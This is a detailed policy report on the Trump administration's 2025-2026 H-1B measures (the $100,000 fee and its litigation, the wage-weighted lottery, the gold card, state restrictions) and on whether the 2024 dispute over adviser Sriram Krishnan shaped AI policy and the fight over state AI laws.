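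USCIS published the detailed rules on 20 October, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project records. An employer had to pay for a new petition if:

- the worker was outside the United States and had no valid H-1B visa;
- the worker was in the country, but the employer asked for the visa to be handled at a consulate or the border; or
- the employer asked to change or extend the worker's status inside the country and USCIS found the worker ineligible.

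Employers did not have to pay the $100,000 fee for renewals, for people who already held the visa, or for foreign students who switched to an H-1B without leaving the country. The last exemption was large, because students make up a big share of new H-1B workers. A company could hire an Indian graduate of the University of Texas without paying the fee, but would have to pay it to hire an equally good engineer living in Bangalore.

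The Secretary of Homeland Security could also waive the payment in the national interest for a person, a company or a whole industry. USCIS said such waivers would be "extraordinarily rare" and would require, among other things, that no American was available for the job.

These rules put most of the burden on employers that recruit directly from abroad. Large outsourcing firms recruit heavily this way, and the evidence of low pay is strongest for them. But hospitals, schools and universities also recruit from abroad. Washington University in St. Louis told a court that its anaesthesiology department had planned to file one petition the week the order took effect and two more soon afterwards.

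Restrictionists thought the exemptions were too generous. In *H-1B executive order should signal Congress*, a post for the restrictionist group NumbersUSA, Barbaro predicted that "loopholes and exceptions" would limit the order's effect and hoped it would push Congress to legislate. Raymond reported in July 2026 that few employers had paid. The payment probably deterred some hiring from abroad, and some employers probably hired people who were exempt.

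### What Trump said it was for

Trump wrote that employers had used the H-1B to replace Americans with "lower-paid, lower-skilled labor". He wanted to raise the cost of doing so "while still permitting companies to hire the best of the best". His position combined the populists' complaint of December 2024 with Musk's claim about exceptional talent.

Some of the evidence he cited was good. The share of H-1B workers in computer-related jobs had grown from 32% in fiscal 2003 to an average of more than 65% in the five most recent years, and some of the heaviest users of the visas were outsourcing firms. Other evidence was selective. He cited Bound, Khanna and Morales's finding that foreign recruitment had hurt American computer scientists, but left out their finding that other Americans gained. He also listed companies that had laid off thousands of people while winning approval for H-1B workers.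 Like Sanders's similar figures, this does not show that the H-1B workers replaced the people who were laid off.

The order was also broader than its justification. Trump's complaints were about information technology, but employers of doctors and teachers had to pay too. Judge Leo Sorokin, who later heard the states' challenge, noted that the proclamation's employment figures did not specifically address state employers, nonprofits or universities.

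### The first ruling, for the government

Opponents filed three main lawsuits. A group of unions, schools, religious organisations and a nurse-recruitment business sued in California on 3 October 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued in Washington on 16 October, and the Association of American Universities joined it a week later. Twenty states sued in Massachusetts in December.

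The Chamber's case was the first to be decided. The Chamber argued that Congress had already set the cost of an H-1B petition and that the president could not override that with a $100,000 payment. On 23 December Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the government. She found that Congress had given the president broad power over entry, that he could use it to address domestic economic problems, and that the payment did not unlawfully displace the existing fees because it had a different purpose (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*). In her view, the case rested on "a straightforward reading" of the statutes (quoted in Miller Mayer's *District Court Rules Against Plaintiffs in $100,000 H-1B Fee Lawsuit*, 2026).

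The parties had argued at length about whether H-1B workers help or harm the economy, but Howell wrote that the policy's "ultimate wisdom" was not for the courts to judge. The Chamber had also claimed that the agencies broke the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules. According to CUPA-HR, an association for university personnel staff, that claim failed along with the main one because the Chamber's lawyers had conceded that it would fail if the proclamation was lawful.

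The Chamber appealed within a week, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed to move quickly. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs 6–3, holding that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. A president therefore needs explicit permission in a statute to raise revenue. The Chamber's lawyer, Adam Unikowsky, told the D.C. Circuit that the H-1B payment was "plainly" a tax in this sense (Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* (2026)). At the hearing on 9 March, two of the judges seemed uneasy with the government's argument that courts could not review the payment at all, according to Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of Ameri, et al*. Their unease about that argument does not show how they would rule on the payment itself.

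### The second ruling, for the states

On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin reached the opposite result in the Massachusetts case. Clean Up City of St. Augustine's blog post *Read Judge Leo Theodore Sorokin's June 8, 2026 Decision* (2026) reproduces his opinion. The states said the payment would make it harder to staff public universities, schools and hospitals, and the government did not dispute that this gave them the right to sue.

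The government first argued that courts may not second-guess visa decisions. Sorokin answered that the states were challenging the president's power to create the policy, not the refusal of any particular visa, and that a court can review such a challenge.

Sorokin then had to decide whether the $100,000 payment was a user fee or a tax. A user fee covers the cost of a service the payer receives, as when an employer pays USCIS to examine a petition, while a tax raises money or discourages an activity and need not match any cost. Congress lets the Department of Homeland Security set immigration fees to recover the full cost of its adjudication and naturalisation services, including those it provides free to asylum applicants. The department had used that power to set some of the ordinary H-1B fees. All the fees on a petition had previously totalled at most $7,595. Sorokin concluded that the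 $100,000 payment functioned as a tax and not a permissible user fee, according to CWC's *Federal Court Strikes Down $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

Sorokin then had to decide whether Congress had given the president power to impose such a tax. Sections 212(f) and 215(a) mention restrictions, limitations and rules but not taxes. He relied on the Supreme Court's tariff decision and wrote that "ambiguous language is not sufficient" to delegate the taxing power, as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Trump's $100K H-1B visa application fee rejected by judge*. The government had conceded that this power was "core to Congress", according to The Insightful Immigration Blog's account of the opinion.

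He also found that the agencies had broken the Administrative Procedure Act by exceeding their authority and by making what was in effect a new rule without publishing a proposal and inviting comments. He found the rule "arbitrary and capricious" as well, the Act's term for a decision without adequate reasons.

Sorokin's judgment cancelled the agencies' instructions for collecting the money. *State of California et al v. Noem et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2026) lists the cancelled documents, including memos, emails and the State Department's question-and-answer page, all "insofar as they impose a $100,000 payment obligation". The proclamation itself is not among the documents quoted there, which helps to explain how Trump could renew it three months later.

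Sorokin's decision favoured employers, but he partly paused it soon afterwards, on 12 June, so that the government could ask the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, for a longer pause (Fredrikson (2026)). For *With uncertainty surrounding the H-1B visa fee, some U.S. businesses unsure* (2026), CBS News interviewed Kishore Khandavalli, a former H-1B holder who runs a software consultancy in Dallas where nearly half of the 380 employees are on the visa. He said there were not enough Americans with the skills he needed. Critics of the programme have companies like his in mind, and he had a strong interest in the outcome.

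On 24 July three First Circuit judges, all appointed by Democratic presidents, refused the government's request, finding that it had not shown it was likely to win its appeal. The refusal left Sorokin's decision in effect but did not decide the appeal.

### Why the two judges disagreed

Trial judges Howell and Sorokin reached opposite conclusions on whether the payment was lawful (CUPA-HR, 2026), although both considered the same proclamation and statutes. Barack Obama appointed both judges, so the appointing president's party does not explain their disagreement.

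Howell started from the president's power over entry, which the Supreme Court had read very broadly when it upheld Trump's travel ban in 2018. On that approach, the payment is one of the restrictions a president may choose. The government has a good argument here, because if Trump may shut out every new H-1B worker, as he did in 2020, it seems odd that he may not admit some of them on a condition.

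Sorokin started from Congress's power to tax. On his approach, a president may be able to bar foreign workers without being able to charge for their entry, because a power to charge would let him raise money that Congress never approved. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in the tariff case, where the statute let a president block imports altogether, and it refused to read that statute as also letting him tax them.

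Howell ruled two months before the tariff decision, and Sorokin ruled less than four months after it. Howell's ruling would be harder to justify today, but the tariff decision does not settle the matter, since it concerned a different statute and goods instead of people. Lynden Melmed, a former chief counsel of USCIS, said that the case was really about whether Congress or the president sets immigration policy (Bloomberg Government's *Congress’ Taxing Power Key to Trump Loss on $100,000 H-1B Fee*). If the D.C. Circuit agrees with Howell and the First Circuit agrees with Sorokin, the Supreme Court will probably have to resolve the conflict.

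### A second attempt at the fee

The White House said it was confident of winning on appeal, but in August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security also proposed a permanent fee of $103,265. This time the administration used the ordinary procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must consider public comments before finalizing it. The comment period ran to 24 September, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

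The new fee would apply to petitions subject to the annual limit, so universities and research nonprofits would not have to pay it. The states had cited the difficulties of these institutions in their case against the first payment.

Following the ordinary procedure would fix one of the defects Sorokin found, but whether the department has the authority to charge the fee would still be in question. It may charge enough to recover the cost of its adjudication and naturalisation services, but examining one H-1B petition does not cost $103,265. The department would have to show that it can charge H-1B employers for a large part of its other costs. Bloomberg's *Trump Devises New $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee After Court Defeat* (2026) described the proposal as a broader levy to help finance the administration's immigration crackdown. If much of the money would go to arrests and deportations, the fee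 will be hard to defend as a charge for processing applications. If employers paid it for all 85,000 places, it would raise nearly $8.8 billion a year, which makes it look even more like a tax.

### The September 2026 measures

Trump renewed the original proclamation on 18 September 2026, when it was about to expire, under the same title, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2026). The renewal runs to 21 September 2027, according to *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (The New Indian Express, 2026). In *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anderson (2026) pointed out that a court had blocked the fee Trump was renewing.

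On the same day, Trump signed an executive order about employers that lay off Americans. absalom01 (2026) reposted the full text in *Enhancing Program Integrity and Interagency Coordination* on Free Republic, a conservative forum. The order requires three departments to consider, at every stage of an H-1B application, whether the employer has directly or indirectly laid off similar American workers in the past year, or plans to. It also gave the Labor Department 30 days to start reviewing past applications for violations.

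The word "indirectly" could matter a great deal because officials could now hold a client company's layoffs against the outsourcer that takes over the work. But the order requires them only to take layoffs "into account". It does not specify how much weight to give them or require a refusal, so its effect depends on how the departments apply it.

Trump again justified the measures by saying that H-1B workers earn at least $9,000 less than comparable Americans, and up to $20,000 less in industries that rely on the visa. The $9,000 figure is close to Nice's estimate for firms that depend heavily on H-1B workers, but it is too high for the programme as a whole if Clemens, or He and Ozimek, are right.

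The administration is also working to raise prevailing wages, as Trump ordered in the 2025 proclamation, and to end the grace period of up to 60 days that H-1B workers have to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Critics of the visa on both the left and the right have complained that it ties workers to their employers, and ending the grace period would make workers more dependent on them.

In December 2026 the renewed proclamation is still in place, but according to the latest reports employers do not have to pay the $100,000. Pavithran (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, reported that in mid-September both appeals were undecided and employers were still paying the old fees of a few thousand dollars. Pavithran also reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was among the large H-1B users expanding in India. The Chamber had warned in 2025 that the payment would drive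 work abroad, though companies also expand in India for other reasons.

### A lottery weighted by wages

The most lasting change so far, weighting the visa lottery by wage level, drew much less attention. The 2025 proclamation directed the Department of Homeland Security to favour "high-skilled and high-paid" workers, and the department proposed the weighting within days. It finalised the rule in December 2025, in time for the spring 2026 lottery for fiscal 2027.

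Under the old system, each person had one entry. Now the number depends on the highest of the four wage levels that the offered salary reaches for that occupation and area, from one entry at Level I to four at Level IV. If several employers register the same person, the lowest level counts, so a friendly company can't improve the person's odds by adding a higher offer.

The department calculated how weighting would change each person's chance of selection. Under a purely random draw, everyone would have had a 29.59% chance. Weighting puts about 1.94 entries per person into the pool on average, so each entry has a 15.29% chance. The department multiplied that figure by a person's number of entries to get their overall chance.

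| Wage level | Entries | Chance in a random draw | Chance in the weighted draw | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 29.59% | 15.29% | 48% lower |
| II | 2 | 29.59% | 30.58% | 3% higher |
| III | 3 | 29.59% | 45.87% | 55% higher |
| IV | 4 | 29.59% | 61.16% | 107% higher |

These estimates somewhat exaggerate the difference because a person can win only once. A fourth entry doesn't help if one of the first three has already won. With this correction, the chance is roughly 17% at Level I and 53% at Level IV, an advantage of about three to one instead of four to one.

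An employer near a boundary can improve its chances with a fairly small raise. In the earlier example, software developers in a city earn $95,000 at the 34th percentile and $115,000 at the median. An offer of $110,000 gets two entries and, by the department's estimate, a 31% chance of selection. Raising the offer by $5,000 gets a third entry and a 46% chance.

The system still does not pick the best-paid people, because wage levels compare workers only with others in the same occupation and area. An experienced worker in a poorly paid occupation can get four entries, while a new graduate with a much larger salary in AI research gets one. That is why the Institute for Progress expected the large outsourcers to gain slightly from weighting.

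TRAC, a research organisation that analyses government records, expected the fee and the weighting together to reduce participation and to change which jobs and places the visas went to. Some effects may already be visible around Dallas. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that home prices in Collin County, which is popular with Indian H-1B families, had fallen 9% in a year, against 4% in the wider metropolitan area. It attributed the fall to the new fee, higher salary requirements and the preference for well-paid applicants. The larger drop in Collin County suggests that the visa changes played a part, but prices there had risen so quickly that they might have fallen anyway.

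### The gold card

On the day he signed the H-1B proclamation, Trump also created the "Trump Gold Card". It offers people who pass vetting a faster route to permanent residence for $1 million, according to RedState (2025), a conservative news site. A company can sponsor an employee for $2 million.

Only Congress can create a new kind of visa, so Trump's gold card order tells officials to treat the payment as evidence that the applicant qualifies under EB-1 or EB-2, two existing green-card categories. Gold cards therefore count toward the same annual total as other employment-based green cards, and the country cap still applies. An applicant from France might get a green card quickly, while one from India would join the long Indian queue.

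The gold card has little to do with what either wing wanted in 2024. It selects people by wealth, and an outstanding young engineer is unlikely to have $1 million to pay for one.

### Congress and the country cap

All the changes described so far came from the president or his departments, and a later president could undo most of them. Congress could make lasting changes, and its members have proposed both loosening and tightening the rules. In November 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, announced a bill to abolish the H-1B, except for 10,000 visas a year for doctors and nurses, which would be phased out over a decade. In February 2026 Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, proposed ending the programme from 2027.

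Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wanted to raise the basic limit from 65,000 to 130,000. Senators Charles Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, revived a long-standing bill that would keep the visa but make employers pay more and recruit Americans first. Congress had passed none of these by October 2026. That month, Rykowski (2026) wrote in *Trump Continues Crackdown on H-1B Visas*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, that Trump's measures were not enough without legislation.

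The country cap has not changed either. Nation of Immigrators, an immigration lawyers' blog, noted that members of Congress who wanted to reform it could start from the detailed text of the EAGLE Act of 2022, but that they might not have the votes. Trump's recent measures emphasise layoffs, wages and abuse of the programme, and he has not made the cap a priority. The proposal that started the attack on Krishnan is no closer to becoming law than it was in 2024.

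### Texas and Florida

States cannot change visa rules, but they employ many H-1B workers and can decide not to sponsor more. On 27 January 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies and public universities from filing new H-1B petitions without written permission from the Texas Workforce Commission. He also told them to report how many H-1B workers they had, the workers' jobs and countries of origin, and what the institution had done to find qualified Texans first.

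In October 2025, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis told the state's universities to stop relying on the H-1B visa. In January 2026, the board that oversees them considered a ban on new H-1B hires that would last until 5 January 2027.

Both governors acted on a part of the programme that had hardly featured in the dispute. Loomer and Bannon had complained about technology companies, while universities hire professors, researchers and doctors outside the annual limit. A state can readily restrict its own hiring but has no similar power over hiring by outsourcing firms.

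### Whose demands did the measures meet?

Trump's government described the H-1B much as the populists did. His two orders refer to displaced Americans, suppressed wages and workers forced to train their replacements. But Bannon wanted to abolish the visa and deport its holders, and neither has happened. Loomer wanted fewer visas, and the limit is still 85,000 a year. The user who reposted the September order on Free Republic wrote "Trump gets it", but said he would prefer the whole programme "ended, forever and with prejudice".

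The measures are closest to what Musk proposed on 29 December 2024, after he had softened his position: a much higher minimum salary and a yearly charge for each H-1B worker. The $100,000 payment was a single charge, but it came to about $33,000 a year over a three-year visa. The higher prevailing wages would raise the minimum salary. Musk did not get the additional engineers or the less painful process he had asked for on Christmas Day.

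Ramaswamy had promised in 2023 to replace the lottery with selection by merit, and the weighted draw is a step in that direction. Policy has also moved partly toward what Sanders wanted. He wanted H-1B pay to be at least the local median, which the pending wage rule would require above entry level, and to stop companies from replacing laid-off Americans. He did not get the scholarships, and the plan to end the grace period conflicts with his demand that workers be free to leave a bad employer.

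Krishnan got nothing he had asked for. The country cap remains, there is no founder visa, and nothing the administration has done since could reasonably be described as an effort to "unlock skilled immigration."

The populists therefore won more than the tech wing did, though less than the size of the fee suggests. Of the main measures, only the weighted lottery clearly changed who gets the 85,000 visas available each year, and it did not change their number. The courts have blocked the fee, the wage rule is unfinished, and the order on layoffs leaves most decisions to officials. The result is closer to what Trump had described since 2017, a programme of the same size for better-paid workers, than to what either side demanded that Christmas.

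## Did the dispute affect AI policy?

On 25 December 2024 Sacks tried to calm Krishnan's critics by posting that Krishnan was only advising on AI and would have "no influence over U.S. immigration policy". New India Abroad reproduces the post in full.

From the public record, Sacks appears to have been right. Nothing published connects Krishnan with the visa measures of the next two years, most of which made skilled foreigners harder to hire, the opposite of what he had wanted. He is not known to have commented publicly on visas while in office. He may have argued privately for provisions that suited AI companies, such as the exemption from the $100,000 fee for foreign students already in the country, but there is no evidence that he did.

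The dispute could still have affected AI policy in other ways. It might have led the White House to keep foreign talent out of its AI plans, or made the populists more hostile to the technology companies before the two sides fought over AI regulation. Both are plausible, but there is little evidence for either.

### Krishnan's work in office

The fullest list of what Krishnan did comes from a critic, the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. Its *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him mainly as an advocate for American AI companies.

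Much of Krishnan's work was diplomacy. He went to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and in May he joined a delegation that discussed American AI technology with Saudi Arabia's crown prince before Trump's own visit. In September he attended the signing of a technology agreement with Britain, alongside which American companies pledged to invest more than $40 billion there. By December the United States had told Britain that it was pausing its commitments.

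At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Krishnan urged other countries to use the American "AI stack" of chips, models and software. He also told the European Union to be "less focused on doomerism". Sridhar Vembu, not Krishnan, brought up the movement of engineers from India to America. Vembu, who founded the Indian software company Zoho and had once wanted to hire Krishnan, said "Brain drain is costly," according to Business Today's *‘Brain drain is costly,’ laments Sridhar Vembu* (2026).

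On domestic policy, Krishnan helped draft the AI Action Plan of July 2025, a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and a March 2026 framework for Congress. His exact contribution to the Action Plan is unclear. Several accounts credit him as a co-author, but he did not sign its introduction, as Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio did. Trump named Krishnan as the leading figure behind the December order and said, "Without him, things on AI would not function well."

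That remark appears in American Kahani's *Sriram Krishnan Departs the White House*, an admiring retrospective that sometimes gives him too much credit. For example, it links him closely to Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, the day after Krishnan started work, so he can hardly have been central to its creation.

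In early 2026 Krishnan moved to the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House. That May he helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI would show the government new AI models before releasing them. The government would have 30 days to test each one for security risks, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

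At a Politico conference in September 2025, the month Trump introduced the H-1B fee, Krishnan said the Action Plan was about building data centres and power plants, giving AI companies the "capacity and resources" to lead, and getting the world to use American technology. The priorities he listed did not include recruiting engineers from abroad.

### What the Action Plan left out

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with about 90 recommendations to federal agencies on subjects from electricity supply to biological weapons. The archived text, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains no recommendation on immigration, visas or recruiting researchers from abroad.

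The plan does deal with skilled people, but nearly always as Americans to train or staff for the government to hire. It asks agencies to:

- fund AI training in schools, colleges and apprenticeships;
- retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI;
- find and train the electricians and heating and cooling technicians needed to build data centres;
- recruit leading AI researchers into the federal government.

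The last of these could in principle include immigrants, though many federal jobs are open only to citizens. Foreigners otherwise appear mostly as customers, allies or security risks. Bannon could have accepted most of the language about workers in the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which states that "American workers are central" to the administration's AI policy and that AI will complement their work, not replace it.

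*Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, an analysis on the law and national security site Just Security, called the plan's silence on immigration "a critical omission". It also found the omission politically unsurprising, because skilled immigration was one of the most sensitive issues dividing Trump's technologists from his base. If so, the quarrel over Krishnan may have affected AI policy by leading the people who wrote it, including Krishnan and his main defender, to avoid the subject.

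Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had a section on attracting foreign AI talent, which included instructions to speed up visas for researchers. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and his administration's AI plan did not replace that section.

But the omission can be explained without the events of December 2024. Trump's first major order on AI, in February 2019, was also about training Americans, and it directed agencies to prefer citizens for AI fellowships where the law allowed. Krishnan was then a product manager with no connection to the government. By July 2025 the administration was also restricting foreign students, and a plan that called for more of them would have contradicted the president's policy. The dispute probably added one more reason to leave the subject out, but the plan would most likely have omitted it anyway. None of its authors has explained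 the choice publicly.

### How much American AI depends on immigrants

Immigration policy matters to AI companies because so many of the people they need were born abroad. Just Security collected several figures in July 2025:

- About half of the AI researchers in the United States with doctorates are foreign-born.
- Immigrants founded almost two-thirds of the top AI start-ups.
- Of the immigrants who founded AI start-ups, 72% had arrived on student visas.
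- Three-quarters of the new "Superintelligence" team at Meta, the owner of Facebook, are first-generation immigrants.

The start-up figure matches a 2023 count by the National Foundation for American Policy, which found at least one immigrant founder at 28 of 43 leading AI companies. Most start-ups have several founders, so this does not mean that two-thirds of founders are immigrants. The foundation also found that 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields were on student visas. The student figure is several years old, and the foundation favours more immigration, but both shares are large enough that modest errors would matter little.

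However, "foreign-born" includes people who came as children and people who, like Krishnan, have been citizens for years. The figures therefore show how much past immigration has contributed to American AI, but not how many of today's researchers a new visa rule would affect.

Restrictions on student visas could harm American AI more than the H-1B fee, although the fee has had far more attention. Most future founders enter the country as students, and few as experienced engineers on an H-1B. Those who come to study are exempt from the fee if they stay on to work. The per-country cap on green cards matters later, because an Indian researcher waiting for a green card cannot easily leave a job to start a company.

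Restrictionists have a fair answer to some of this. Half of the researchers with doctorates are American-born, the best immigrants can already apply for an EB-1 green card, and the ordinary H-1B mostly goes to software engineers who do not do AI research. A government could protect the flow of AI researchers while heavily cutting the rest of the programme. The Action Plan could have revived the House's 2022 exemption for people with science doctorates, but did not.

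### Have the visa changes altered recruitment?

People in the industry made confident predictions when Trump announced the fee. Nolan (2025), in *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee could choke off startups’ access to AI talent*, reported that it could also make the largest technology companies more dominant. A company that pays its best researchers millions of dollars can absorb another $100,000, but for a start-up with ten employees, the fee might equal a year of someone's salary.

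By the end of October, start-up representatives were pressing the White House for an exemption from the fee. They warned that it would handicap new companies in AI, space exploration and other fields, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Startups Seek Solutions to Avoid Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2025). Because they were lobbying, they had an incentive to describe the harm as severe.

Outlook Money reported that an AI start-up in San Francisco treated the fee as an opportunity and publicly invited H-1B workers to apply for jobs. The fee did not apply to workers who already held the visa, so the offer was less expensive than it sounded.

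No study has yet measured whether the fee changed hiring by AI companies. Any effect may be small, since few employers paid the fee and many of the people AI companies want were exempt. The weighted lottery could matter more over time because leading AI laboratories pay well above typical local wages.

The evidence for universities is stronger. In the autumn of 2025, the Institute of International Education surveyed American universities and found that new international enrollments had fallen by 17% in a year. Most of the universities that reported a decline blamed problems with visa applications. The survey covered every subject, so it does not show how many future AI researchers went elsewhere. The students had also made their plans before Trump announced the H-1B fee in September, so that year's student visa delays and restrictions are more likely causes.

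### Krishnan's departure

Krishnan announced on X on 6 June 2026 that he would leave his post at the end of the month. He called the job "the privilege of a lifetime" and wrote that after a break he would help to "tackle some of the large challenges facing America" in AI. He gave no reason for leaving, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave post*.

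*The Washington Post*, citing an unnamed person who knew Krishnan's plans, reported that he wanted to start an outside institution to influence technology policy. Sacks said he would remain an outside adviser and told Krishnan that working with him had been "one of the great privileges" of Sacks's time in government, according to IANS's *Indian-American AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan to Leave White House* (2026).

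Some coverage of Krishnan's departure recalled the 2024 controversy over his support for skilled immigration. *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* (Brady, 2026), a short item in a conservative magazine that favours less immigration, mentioned the controversy but did not connect it with his exit. American Kahani described it at length and concluded that he was leaving on his own terms.

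No published evidence shows that the dispute played a part in Krishnan's departure. He stayed for more than seventeen months after it, and Trump praised him in public. Four days before Krishnan announced he was leaving, Trump signed an order on testing AI models, a subject Krishnan had been working on. If the populists had forced him out, they would probably have claimed the credit. Krishnan may have had private reasons for leaving, and a friend's warm farewell is poor evidence about them.

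He continued to speak for the administration in his last days there and just after he left. In an interview with the *Financial Times* published on 3 July, he promised there would be no "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. PYMNTS, in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*, interpreted this to mean that companies would not need a formal licence.

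### The vote on state AI laws

The two wings of Trump's coalition clashed again in 2025, over who should regulate AI. Congress had passed no general AI law, so states had begun to write their own. Technology companies complained that they would have to follow fifty sets of rules. They wanted pre-emption, meaning federal action that overrides state laws.

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote the Senate's version, which tied the ban to federal broadband money. Sacks supported the ban. Bannon campaigned against it on his show, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, called it "AI amnesty". Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, admitted that she hadn't known about the clause and would otherwise have voted against the bill.

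Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz, then abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban altogether.

The Senate was less united than the vote suggests. Several senators had been willing to accept some form of the ban a day earlier, and Cruz voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Still, the companies and their allies in the White House had lost badly, and the populists had helped to defeat them.

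The Action Plan, published three weeks later, took a more careful position. It advised the government not to send AI funding to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but also not to interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". That autumn, Sacks and his allies in Congress tried again to pass pre-emption, this time in the annual defence bill, but failed.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 with Krishnan and Cruz beside him. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold broadband money from those states. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a national law for Congress to consider. Brady overstates the order's effect in saying it "limited state regulation of AI". A president cannot cancel a state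 law by executive order, so every law on the list would stay in force until a court struck it down or Congress overrode it. Bannon made a similar point, calling the order unenforceable.

### Did the same camps meet again?

In part they did. The table compares positions on skilled visas, some of them from after December 2024, with positions on state AI laws.

| Person | Skilled visas | State AI laws |
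|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Abolish the H-1B | Opposed overriding them |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | Abolish the H-1B, with a temporary exception for medical staff | Opposed overriding them |
| Ron DeSantis | Told Florida's universities to stop relying on the H-1B | Opposed overriding them |
| Bernie Sanders | Make H-1B workers more expensive and freer to move | Voted to remove the ban |
| David Sacks | Defended Krishnan's proposal on country caps | Wanted to override them |
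| Sriram Krishnan | Remove the country caps | Helped draft the December 2025 order |
| Elon Musk | Keep the H-1B but charge employers more | Backed a California AI safety bill in 2024 |
| Ted Cruz | Has proposed both far more H-1B visas and tighter rules | Wrote the Senate's version of the ban |
| Donald Trump | Keep the H-1B but restrict it | Signed the December 2025 order |

Bannon and Sacks were on opposite sides of the disputes over skilled immigration and AI regulation, and Greene and DeSantis took the populist position on both. The disputes overlapped in November 2025. While Sacks's allies were trying to amend the defence bill, Trump told Laura Ingraham that the country lacked certain talents. Conservatives such as Chip Roy, a Texas congressman, objected. "I have massive concerns with H-1Bs," Roy said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s H-1B Push Gets Blowback From ‘America-First’ Republicans*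 (2025). Greene announced her bill to abolish the visa that month and also defended states' right to regulate AI.

The populists complained in both fights that rich men from the technology industry were using their access to Trump for their own benefit. In 2024 Loomer had accused them of wanting government jobs to enrich themselves. A year later Sacks had to defend the government paperwork that let him keep hundreds of technology investments while advising on AI. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported critics' claim that it gave him "carte blanche". Their case was more specific than Loomer's because they could point to particular documents and holdings.

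Musk fits the pattern least well. He was the H-1B's loudest defender, but in August 2024 he had supported a California AI safety bill that most of the industry opposed. By the Senate vote, he had left the government and fallen out with Trump. AI companies were divided too. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued publicly against the ten-year ban on them.

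The 99 senators also do not divide along the lines of the 2024 dispute. Sanders voted with Mike Lee, who had sponsored the bill to remove the country caps. Many had reasons unrelated to immigrants or Trump's coalition. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and Nashville's musicians, whose voices Tennessee law shields from AI imitation. Republican governors wrote to defend their states' powers, and Democrats distrusted the companies and did not want to help Trump pass his bill.

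The visa dispute therefore does not explain the Senate vote. Nearly all of the 99 senators would presumably have voted the same way if Trump had never appointed Krishnan. At most, the dispute made Bannon's side more willing to fight Sacks, and even that is uncertain, since Bannon distrusted large technology companies long before December 2024. Just Security described skilled immigration and the ban on state AI laws as two divisions within the same coalition, which seems more accurate than saying the first caused the second.

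### New divisions in 2026

The White House continued to oppose state AI laws in 2026. Its officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, according to an Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The framework it sent Congress in March repeated much of the Action Plan. By then Blackburn, who had defeated the ban in July 2025, was working on a national AI law of her own. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, an unofficial reference page, lists her bill among those the administration supported. If that is right, she had moved closer to Sacks on a national standard, though in return she wanted protections that the 2025 ban had lacked.

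Platformer focused on a change within the administration. By May, officials were considering a government review of powerful AI models before their release, a Biden idea that some of them had once mocked. Trump's order of 2 June asked, but did not require, companies to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests. The labels of 2024 fitted poorly by then, as Krishnan's part in these events shows. He had spent most of his time in office arguing that the government should leave AI companies alone, or "let them cook", but then helped to arrange for the government to inspect their models before release.

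National security concerns prompted the June order, and neither Bannon nor Musk had raised them in the argument over visas. National security also divided the government and Anthropic, which the Pentagon blacklisted early in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Jerusalem Post reported that relations had improved by June.

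The populists, meanwhile, were opposing new data centres, an issue with more appeal outside Washington. Some of those close to Trump warned him that AI was becoming a political risk because so many people objected to data centres near their homes. In his State of the Union speech in February, Trump said he had told the big technology companies to build their own power plants. Data centres had been one of the main items on Krishnan's list at the Politico conference, so the populists were again opposing something he had promoted, this time because of electricity rather than his views on immigration.
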